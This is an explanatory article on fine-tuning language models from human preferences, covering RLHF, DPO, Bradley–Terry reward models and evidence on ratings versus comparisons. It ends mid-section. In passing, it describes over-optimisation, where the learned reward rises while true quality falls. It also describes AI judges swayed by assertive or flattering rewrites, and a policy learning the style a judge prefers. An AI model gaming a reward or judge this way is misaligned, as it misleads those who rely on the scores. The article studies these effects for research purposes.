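# Pairwise and pointwise models of human preference, and over-optimisation in preference-based fine-tuning

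## How language models are fine-tuned on human preferences

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training in which developers use human judgements of quality to change how the model responds. By then the model can write fluent text because it has learned to predict the next word across a very large corpus, and it has usually also trained on example answers written by people. Neither kind of training provides direct evidence about which of two fluent answers a person would prefer. Raters supply that evidence by comparing two responses to the same prompt (a pairwise judgement) or by scoring one response on its own (a pointwise judgement). Most methods start from comparisons and later convert them into scores.

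In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a *policy* that assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. The methods described here all penalise the trained policy for moving away from π_ref.

### Preference data

A preference dataset is a list of triples, each containing a prompt x, the response y_w that the rater preferred and the response y_l that the rater rejected (w for winner, l for loser). *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) breaks the process that produces these triples into its parts. The experimenter chooses where the prompts come from and which models write the two responses. Often one model writes both, and μ then denotes the distribution from which it samples them. The remaining part, which the experimenter cannot choose, is the *preference probability*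 p(y ≻ y'), the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'.

No dataset contains the probability that a rater prefers one response to another. Each label is a single draw from it. If 80% of raters would choose y over y', one comparison has an 80% chance of recording a win for y, and that record would look the same if every rater preferred y.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt at a time. Each ranking was split into all the pairs it implies, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The training set for this step covered 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which gives an idea of how far real preference probabilities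 are from 0 and 1.

### The two-stage method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in its standard form, uses such data in two stages. In the first, developers fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and one response and outputs a number r(x, y). They choose its parameters to minimise, on average over the dataset,

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that p(y ≻ y') equals σ of the difference between two scores.

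The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, and 50 to the score of every response to another, doesn't change it. The zero point of the learned reward is therefore arbitrary, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one. They shifted the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

In the second stage the reward model stays fixed and the policy changes. For each prompt, training maximises

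J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E_π denotes the average over responses that the policy π generates. The second term contains the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues maximised the objective with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm that repeatedly generates responses, scores them and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring ones more likely. They included the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

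This objective has an exact solution, and much of what follows in the field depends on it. Since both terms of J are averages over the same responses, they combine into one:

J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

The denominator inside the logarithm looks like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z(x). Dividing by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution,

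π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + β log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π = π_opt. So the best policy is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the result rescaled.

To see the effect of β, suppose only two responses, A and B, are possible. The reference policy gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and B's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives B about 40%, so A is still more likely despite its lower reward. With β = 0.5, it gives B about 65%, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.9%.

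### Direct preference optimisation

Nobody can evaluate π_opt directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Sampling does not help much either, because Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, and rare responses with very high rewards dominate that average. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculated in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that when rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate needs roughly 10^40 samples.

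Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train towards the same optimum without ever computing Z(x). Their method, DPO, starts by solving the formula for π_opt for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Any reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy, and the policy determines the reward up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now take two responses to the same prompt and subtract:

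r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

The term β log Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both responses. The reward-model loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so we can substitute the right-hand side into that loss, replacing π_opt with π, the policy being trained. The procedure then uses the policy's own log-probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

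The expression that remains deserves a name. The *margin* h is the log-probability ratio of preferred to rejected response under the policy, minus the same ratio under the reference policy:

h(y_w, y_l) = log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ).

In this notation the DPO loss for one comparison is simply

−log σ(βh).

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so h = 0 and the model's implied preference probability, σ(βh), is one half for every pair. Raising it to 80% requires βh = log 4. With β = 0.1, the default in the code that accompanies *Direct Preference Optimization*, the margin h must reach about 13.9, so the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of 4^10, about a million, relative to the reference policy. The average change per token is small, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over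 its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model generates one by one). Over two hundred tokens, a margin of 13.9 is about 0.07 per token.

The β log Z(x) term cancels only because the two rewards being subtracted are for responses to the same prompt. If the responses were to different prompts x and x', β log Z(x) − β log Z(x') would remain. With a single response and an ordinary reward, β log Z(x) would remain in the equation for the policy's log-probability, and no one can estimate it. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the reward with its quantile among the reference policy's own responses. This quantile is uniformly distributed for every prompt (so long as ties are negligible), so Z has the known value β(e^(1/β) − 1). But their method needs a numerical score for each response, which a preference dataset does not contain.

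DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model reaches the minimum of its loss (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*). Even then, they are only guaranteed to agree at the end of an ideal optimisation, and may differ along the way. Several later methods keep the structure of DPO and change only the shape of the loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) writes the losses in this family as g(βh), where g is a convex function, and DPO is the case g(z) = −log σ(z). All of these methods can be called *direct alignment methods*, since they train the policy on comparisons with a supervised loss and use no separate reward model.

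### What "pairwise" and "pointwise" refer to

The literature describes Bradley–Terry reward models as both "pointwise" and "pairwise". Azar and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry score r(x, y) a "pointwise reward" because it belongs to one response. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) classify the training of Bradley–Terry reward models as pairwise because the data are pairs. Both usages are correct, but they conflict because the same two terms are used for three separate design choices.

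Raters can score a single response, for example 4 out of 5, or say which of two responses is better. According to *Lecture 8*, Nathan Lambert's course material on preference data, almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a preferred and a rejected response, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. For example, InstructGPT's contractors also rated overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model was trained on their rankings.

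Another choice is how many responses a reward model evaluates at once. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, defines a pointwise reward model as a function that takes a prompt and one response and returns a score, and a pairwise reward model as one that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the better response. To rank N responses, a pointwise model needs N evaluations, while a pairwise model needs on the order of N log N, or N² if it compares every response with every other. Jian and colleagues consider pairwise ranking impractical for large-scale sampling or for reinforcement learning, where the model has to evaluate new responses at every step. A pairwise model's choice can also change when the order of the two responses is switched. For both reasons, *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, trains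 the generator on pointwise scores, although it uses pairwise preferences to help train the reward model that produces them.

The last choice concerns the training objective, which can act on levels or on differences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, isolate it by holding everything else constant. They start from numerical ratings of several responses to each prompt and compare two ways of fitting the same kind of function f to them. *Value regression* minimises the squared error on each rating,

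( f(x, y) − rating(y) )²,

and *value difference regression* minimises the squared error on the gap between two ratings for the same prompt,

( [f(x, y) − f(x, y')] − [rating(y) − rating(y')] )².

In both cases the raters did the same thing and the model scores one response at a time, so only the objective is pairwise or pointwise here. Differencing removes anything that affects all responses to a prompt equally, such as a point that raters take off every answer to a hard question, by the same algebra that cancels Z(x) in DPO. It also discards some of the information in the absolute ratings. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear models neither method is always better, because differencing removes the bias from prompt-wide effects but can increase the variance of the estimate.

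The table shows how some common designs combine the three choices. In the table, a "generative judge" is a language model that writes its verdict as text.

| Design | What raters provide | Responses judged at once | What the objective acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Comparisons | One | Difference of two scores |
| DPO | Comparisons | One | Margin between two responses |
| Pairwise generative judge | Comparisons | Two | Name of the better response |
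| Pointwise generative judge | Ratings | One | Level of each rating |
| Value difference regression | Ratings | One | Difference of two ratings |

The standard reward model is thus pointwise, although its labels and objective are pairwise. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, since comparisons from one ranking are strongly correlated. They instead processed each ranking as a unit. Because the model is pointwise, they could score each of the nine responses once and compute all 36 differences from those scores. A model that reads two responses together would have had to process all 36 pairs.

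DPO also combines pointwise and pairwise elements, since the policy assigns each response its own probability and the loss compares the probabilities of two responses. The loss does not fix either probability on its own, so the probability of the preferred response can fall during training while the loss improves, provided that the probability of the rejected response falls by a larger factor.

### Offline and online training, and win rates

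Training is *offline* when the responses come from a fixed policy, typically in a dataset collected beforehand, and *online* when the policy being trained generates new responses as it changes. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) define the terms this way in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. PPO is online and DPO in its original form is offline, but the choice of loss does not determine whether training is online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes semi-online versions of DPO that update the generating model after a set number of steps. If the model is updated at every step, the method is fully online. Online training does not require people to label the new responses, since a trained model can judge them.

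Researchers mostly measure the result of fine-tuning by the *win rate* against a baseline, which is the probability that a rater prefers the trained policy's response to the baseline's, averaged over prompts and over the responses of both. A single response y also has an average win rate, p(y ≻ μ), which is the probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn from μ. Win rates are hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. In the evaluation by Ouyang and colleagues, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of cases, but in only 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. Comparisons between methods therefore use the same baseline. *Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, measures both DPO and PPO against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and reports that DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO about 57%.

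## Ratings and comparisons as training data

The choice between ratings and comparisons matters because they preserve different parts of the same opinion.

### What each label records

A rating of 6 out of 7 records a level. The rater thinks the response is good, and not merely better than some alternative. Two ratings also record an intensity, because a 7 and a 2 are further apart than a 7 and a 6. But the number depends on the rater as well as on the response. In the simplest model,

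rating = quality of the response + leniency of the rater + noise.

Some raters are more lenient than others, and a rater's leniency can drift over a session. For example, someone who has just read twenty poor answers may be generous to a mediocre one. If a lenient rater scores one response and a strict rater scores another, the worse response can receive the higher score.

In a comparison, the same person judges both responses at the same moment, so leniency affects both equally and cancels. Raters also differ in how they use the scale. Some use all of it while others stay between 4 and 6, so a one-point gap means more from the second group. Subtracting one rating from the other can't remove this distortion, but a comparison avoids it because the order of the two responses stays the same.

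A comparison doesn't record how good the rater thought each answer was, or how strongly they preferred one to the other. If a rater gives two answers to a cooking question a 6 and a 7, and two answers to a tax question a 2 and a 3, the second answer is rated one point higher in both pairs, so both pairs get the same comparison label. The comparison data don't show that the rater thought both tax answers were bad. A reward model can't recover this either, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. A policy that learns to write the tax answer rated 3 has improved according to the data but still gives bad tax advice.

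The harm done by lenient scoring depends on how the scores are used. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 submissions to a machine learning conference from their abstracts. When it scored papers singly on a ten-point scale, its scores averaged 2.13 points above those of human reviewers, and 97% of them fell between 6 and 8. These scores still ranked the papers about as well as comparisons did, with a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.422, against 0.410 for the comparison-based ranking. But with an acceptance threshold of 6, single scoring rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while comparison rejected 66.4%.

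On the full set of 11,513 submissions, Huang and Zhou adjusted each method's threshold until it rejected the correct share of papers. The single scores then agreed with the human decisions slightly better than the comparisons did, although neither agreed well. Uniform leniency is therefore easy to correct if some reference data exist. It is harder to correct when many people each rate a few responses, because each person's leniency must be estimated separately. The comparisons had no absolute level until Huang and Zhou rescaled the results to run from 1 to 10.

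A single rating or comparison doesn't show how much people differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) addresses this for open-ended prompts with a dataset containing 25 human ratings for each response, as well as strong and weak preferences between pairs.

### People who used both formats

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, independently collected ratings and comparisons of the same responses. Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-tuned model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses from 1 to 7 and compared them in pairs, with "equal" as an option, and human annotators did the same for a smaller sample. The researchers then checked whether the preference implied by each pair of ratings matched the comparison. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

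Most of the disagreement involves ties, so it is less serious than it first appears. In the human data, one format produced a tie and the other a winner for 45% of pairs, while the two formats produced opposite winners for only 14%. Ties were more common in the ratings (41% of pairs) than in the comparisons (31%), as expected when many responses share seven possible scores. When both formats produced a winner, they agreed about two thirds of the time.

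People also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth annotator's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. By the same rule, human ratings and human comparisons agree on about 63% of pairs. The two calculations differ slightly, but they suggest that much of the inconsistency between formats is ordinary noise in judging similar responses. The responses in inconsistent pairs were also closer in perceived quality than those in consistent pairs. Some of the inconsistency, though, seems to come from the format. In one example, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while annotators who rated them singly marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

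The evaluation format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each for best-of-64 sampling, in which Alpaca writes 64 responses and the reward model picks one, and measured win rates on 553 new instructions against DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people compared the responses, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of the time. The reward model trained on ratings raised this by 5.3 points to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it by 11.2 points to 45.1%. When people rated the responses singly, the gains were 5 and 4.3 points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained on the same format. Their data clearly support this only for comparisons, because the 0.7-point difference when people gave ratings is well within sampling error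 for 553 instructions.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found much closer agreement between ratings and comparisons, using a different procedure. For each prompt in Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators first rated two responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and several other qualities, and then chose between them on a graded scale. The correlation between the difference in helpfulness ratings and the graded preference was 0.90. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because annotators who have just rated one response 3 and the other 2 are likely to choose accordingly, and averaging over several annotators raises the correlation by removing noise. Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which shows that comparisons record distinctions that a five-point scale misses.

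Annotators in that project could not declare a tie, but they could choose "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. This option recovers a little of the information about absolute quality that comparisons lose. However, Wang and colleagues excluded those labels from the dataset, so no reward model learned from them.

Agreement between formats does not show which is closer to the truth. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both formats on responses designed to differ in quality. They prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write legal work for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, and recruited 51 practising lawyers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs against a detailed rubric or compared them in pairs. The output of higher intended quality ranked higher 66.9% of the time in comparisons and 54.2% of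 the time in rubric scores, with ties counting as half. After pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task, the average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, and a rubric score took 4.7.

The rubrics awarded and deducted points for specific items, so this result may not apply to a simple overall rating. Length may also explain part of the result, because the outputs intended to be better were usually longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the lower-quality output in 300 pairs to make it longer than the other, and estimated that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for all the comparisons, a win rate of about 56% would remain, barely above the rubric's 54.2%. But length may be part of what makes legal work good, and it may have helped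 the rubric scores too.

### AI judges

Developers often use a language model as the rater, which makes it possible to edit a response and have the same rater judge it again. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four open models as judges, two of about 3 billion parameters and two of about 70 billion. They first recorded which of two responses a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its factual content. The verdict had flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten response.

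About 35% of verdicts flipped when the judges compared responses, but only about 9% flipped when they scored each response from 1 to 7. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three kinds of rewriting, and the larger models were no more resistant overall than the smaller ones.

A low flip rate is not necessarily a merit, because a judge that gives almost every response a 6 will rarely change its verdict. Tripathi and colleagues ran two further tests that bear on this, using prompts with three formatting instructions that a program can check. In the first, both responses followed all three instructions, so the correct verdict was a tie. Scoring produced ties in 85% to 93% of cases and comparison in only 2% to 7%, although the judges could declare one. In the second, one response followed all the instructions and the other broke one to three of them. Both formats usually identified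 the better response, so the scores were not simply insensitive. When the worse response was rewritten to sound assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if only one or two instructions were broken, while the accuracy of scoring stayed stable.

*JudgmentBench* appears to contradict this. Yang and colleagues repeated their study with eight AI graders, and for all eight, comparisons recovered the intended order more often than rubric scores did. The two results are compatible if comparing two responses magnifies every visible difference between them. Tripathi and colleagues varied style while holding quality fixed, so any difference that was magnified counted as an error. In Yang and colleagues' study, quality and length varied together, so magnifying the differences mostly helped the judge recover the intended order. Which format is better for an AI judge would then depend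 on how often the responses differ in style but not in quality. This will be common when both come from the same model, and a policy in training can make it more common by learning the style that the judge prefers.

An AI judge's comparisons can also contradict one another. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model preferred A to B and B to C without preferring A to C in 10.8% of cases, and a 70-billion-parameter one did so in 7.6%. Scores rule out this inconsistency, even if the underlying preferences contain it.

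### Graded comparisons

A *graded comparison* records how much better the preferred response is, for example "slightly better" or "much better". It recovers some of the intensity of preference that a plain comparison loses, and it still cancels out a rater's leniency. It does not recover the absolute level of quality of either response.

The finer grades are less reliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their own graded comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same side again in 34 of the 46 cases they had first graded "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 they had graded "slightly better" (59%). The sample is small, but because of this result the researchers tested their reward model on "much better" pairs only. In HelpSteer2-Preference, different annotators' grades agreed only moderately, with a weighted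 kappa of 0.489 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed pairs where those three still differed widely and the 22% of pairs whose average grade was zero. Kappa then rose to 0.878. Selecting labels that agree necessarily raises kappa, so 0.489 is the better guide to how people grade.

A grade such as "slightly better" has no obvious numerical value, because it can describe either a small difference in quality or a preference held by a narrow majority of raters. For example, almost everyone would prefer a version of an answer with one fewer typo, but call it only slightly better.

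Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, read grades as majorities. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, and training with a soft label z in place of a plain win or loss:

−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ),

where Δ is the reward model's score for the first response minus its score for the second. A clear win has z = 1, a tie z = 0.5, and "slightly better" z = 0.75. The loss for a slight preference is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.75, that is, when Δ = log 3, or about 1.1. With a plain win, a larger Δ always lowers the loss.

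The method assumes that grades are unbiased, meaning that their average over annotators equals the preference probability. Under that assumption, grading makes the labels less noisy. If 80% of people prefer a response, binary labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and their variance is 0.16. If annotators can also declare ties, the labels might instead be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Their average is the same, but their variance is 0.06.

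Liu and colleagues tested this with labels simulated from a strong reward model. On a benchmark unlike the training data, a small Llama model reached 76.7% accuracy with plain labels, 80.2% when ties were possible, 81.0% with five grades and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. On data like the training set, the differences were below one percentage point. The simulated annotators satisfied the assumption by design, so the experiment shows what ideal grading could achieve, whereas real annotators may read "slightly better" as a statement about quality. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta collected four grades for Llama 3 but merged the top two and discarded the rest.

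Wang and colleagues read grades as strengths. With m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", they compared three losses for pairs in which Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's:

- the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(Δ);
- a margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), which asks for a larger gap in score when the preference is stronger;
- a scaled loss, −m log σ(Δ), which counts a "much better" pair three times.

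The same prompts and responses also had ratings, so the researchers could train a regression model on the helpfulness scores and compare the two approaches on matched data. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The table shows their percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which the better response is known.

| Training objective | Trained directly | Trained after regression |
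|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | n/a |
| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley–Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

When trained on comparisons without preference strength, the Bradley–Terry model scored 1.5 points below regression. Scaling the loss by strength reduced the gap to 0.3 points, which is too small to show which is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in the labels. Training first with regression on ratings and then with the scaled loss on comparisons gave the best results, which fits the earlier finding that comparisons distinguish many equally rated responses. Using preference strength did not clearly help DPO. The ordinary, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with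 uncertainty of about three points either way.

The regression model's scores were still easier to interpret, an advantage that accuracy on pairs doesn't measure. They stayed roughly within the 0 to 4 range of the ratings and retained the ratings' meaning, so a developer can use them to discard every response below 3. The scores of the best Bradley–Terry model on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and are useful only for comparing responses to the same prompt.

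### When scores exist and pairing is a choice

Developers sometimes convert numerical scores from raters, automatic checkers or search into pairs before training, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues report that, in early experiments, Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from HelpSteer2's ratings performed worse than those trained on preferences annotators gave directly. Lee and colleagues cite studies in which pairing improved mathematical reasoning and the ranking of speech quality, and others in which it made no consistent difference. They use their own analysis to explain when to expect each result.

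They assume that the average reward has two parts,

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x).

The first part, f, belongs to the class of functions that the model can learn. The second, b, depends only on the prompt and can take any form; for example, it could reflect the difficulty of the question. It is a nuisance term because it does not affect which response to a prompt is best. Value regression fits a function to the scores, and value difference regression fits it to the differences between scores for the same prompt, where b cancels.

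The cooking and tax questions show the effect b can have. Suppose the only feature available to the model is length. The cooking answers, rated 6 and 7, have 100 and 200 words, and the tax answers, rated 2 and 3, have 500 and 600. For each question, an extra 100 words goes with one extra point, and value difference regression recovers this slope of +1 per 100 words. Value regression fits one line to all four points. Because the longer answers belong to the question with the low ratings, the line slopes downwards by 0.88 points per 100 words, and the model prefers the shorter answer to each question. More data of the same kind would not help, since the error comes from the difference between the questions and not from noise.

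Now suppose that b is the same for both questions, so that a single line describes the data and the only source of error is noise in the ratings. The variance of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the sum of squared deviations in length that the method uses. Value regression uses the whole range from 100 to 600 words, which gives a sum of 17 in units of a hundred words. Value difference regression uses only the 100-word gap within each question, which gives a sum of 1, so its slope has 17 times the variance. Differencing discards the contrast between long and short answers to different questions, which is valid evidence here but would be misleading if b differed between the questions.

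Lee and colleagues make this precise for linear models, which score a response by a weighted sum of d features. Their bounds on the expected squared error, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, are

- for value regression: M + σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²
- for value difference regression: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

Here N is the total number of scores, σ² is the variance of their noise, and R is the largest possible score. M contains the terms that arise because no linear function can represent b, and part of it remains however large N becomes. d_C is the number of independent directions in which features vary between responses to the same prompt, so it is at most d. α₀ measures how far the most extreme features exceed typical ones, and α_C measures the same for differences in features.

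Differencing removes M. With no nuisance, M is already zero, and the comparison between the two methods depends on the geometry of the features. If one kind of response is rare, with probability p, informative differences are rare too, and α_C can grow like 1/√p while α₀ stays bounded. If one kind of prompt is rare, the reverse can happen. For the case with no nuisance, Lee and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for value regression, whose leading term is no larger than the one for differences. These are all upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, so Lee and colleagues also ran simulations.

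In the simulations, each method learned from 200 prompts with eight scored responses each and then chose a response for new prompts. *Regret* is the reward of the best available response minus the reward of the chosen one. Responses fell into two groups. Which group was better depended on the prompt, and the researchers controlled how often the data included the less common group. The table shows the regret of value regression minus the regret of value difference regression, so positive numbers mean that differencing did better. For scale, the learnable part of the reward has a typical size of 1.

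| Share of responses from the rarer group | No nuisance | Nuisance of 0.5 | Nuisance of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.839 | −0.815 | −0.569 |
| 2% | −0.004 | +0.019 | +0.249 |
| 20% | −0.0002 | +0.009 | +0.125 |

Without a nuisance, value regression was very slightly better whenever both groups appeared in the data. With a nuisance, differencing was better by a much larger margin. The exception is the top row, where each prompt's data came from only one group, so score differences contain no information about which group is better and differencing fails completely. Except in that situation, a developer does not have to know in advance which method to use. Lee and colleagues also trained mixtures of the two objectives and chose the mixture by its error on held-out score differences, and the result was close to the better of the two methods throughout.

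They then tested both methods on language-model responses. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models scored them. They trained linear models on 800 of the prompts to predict these scores from the language model's internal representation of each response, then used them to pick the best of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. They varied the number of scored responses per training prompt from 2 to 512. Differencing had reliably lower regret for all three reward models from 64 responses upwards, and at 512 it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Preference datasets usually have far fewer responses per prompt. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, ranked at most nine. In a smaller test, models trained on either scores or preferences guided a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. Preferences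 led to 16 correct answers against 15 for scores with one type of model, and 13 against 10 with another, but these differences are too small to favour either method.

The scores in the language-model experiment came from reward models, so they did not vary with fatigue or leniency as human ratings can. With human ratings, the benefit of differencing depends on who rated which responses. If one person rates all the responses to a prompt, that person's leniency affects each score equally, so it becomes part of b and cancels. If different people rate them, the difference in their leniency remains after subtraction.

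## Turning comparisons into scores: the Bradley–Terry model

When raters have only compared responses, a developer who wants scores has to infer them from wins and losses. The standard tool for this is the Bradley–Terry model. As Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Zermelo first described it in 1928 as a way to rate chess players, and Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952.

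### The model and its loss

The model gives each response a positive strength s(y), and a response wins in proportion to its strength:

p(y ≻ y') = s(y) / ( s(y) + s(y') ).

Setting r(y) = log s(y) turns this into the familiar form

p(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ).

The odds of y against y' are then exp(r(y) − r(y')). Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%.

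The reward-model loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed preference. Minimising it therefore means choosing the scores that make the observed labels most likely. Suppose raters compare the same two responses 100 times and one response wins 90 times. If Δ is that response's score minus the other's, the average loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = 0.9, which gives Δ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. If the same response won all 100 comparisons, increasing Δ would always lower the loss, so no finite scores would minimise it.

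### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions for comparisons between those responses, so each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero. If raters also compared responses to different prompts, the scores could share one zero, though it would still be arbitrary. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, and see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

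The unit of the scale is arbitrary in a different way, because it depends on how noisy people's choices are. Suppose that each response has a quality q(y), that a rater perceives this quality plus some random error, and that b measures the typical size of the error. With errors of a suitable shape,

p(y ≻ y') = σ( (q(y) − q(y')) / b ).

We can estimate q/b from comparisons, but not q and b separately. If raters became twice as careful, b would halve and every score gap would double. A pair that used to split 90 to 10 would then split about 99 to 1, even though neither response had changed.

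The unit matters in training because the optimal policy depends on the reward r only through r/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Halving the raters' noise has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Training on comparisons from two teams of raters with the same opinions, one careful and one hurried, would therefore produce different policies at the same β.

Most preference datasets also contain too few comparisons to determine a separate score for each response. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Sun and colleagues contrast these datasets with Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of competing language models. On that site, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model on average.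 Reward models compensate for the shortage of comparisons by computing scores from features of the text, so a response's score depends mostly on how similar responses did in their comparisons.

### What the model assumes

Sun and colleagues derive the model from an account of how raters choose. Each response has a fixed utility. Each rater adds a personal deviation to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. This gives the Bradley–Terry model if the difference between two deviations follows a logistic distribution, and the older Thurstone model if it follows a normal distribution.

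This account contains three separate premises, and each can fail without the others:

- every response to a prompt has a single score, so that all responses lie on one line from worst to best;
- the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, through the logistic function;
- raters are random draws from one population, and their deviations have the same distribution for every response.

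The idea that a single number can represent someone's preferences comes from utility theory, which proves it for preferences that satisfy certain axioms. Lambert thinks human preferences over responses satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because the preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and involve several qualities at once.

### Additivity

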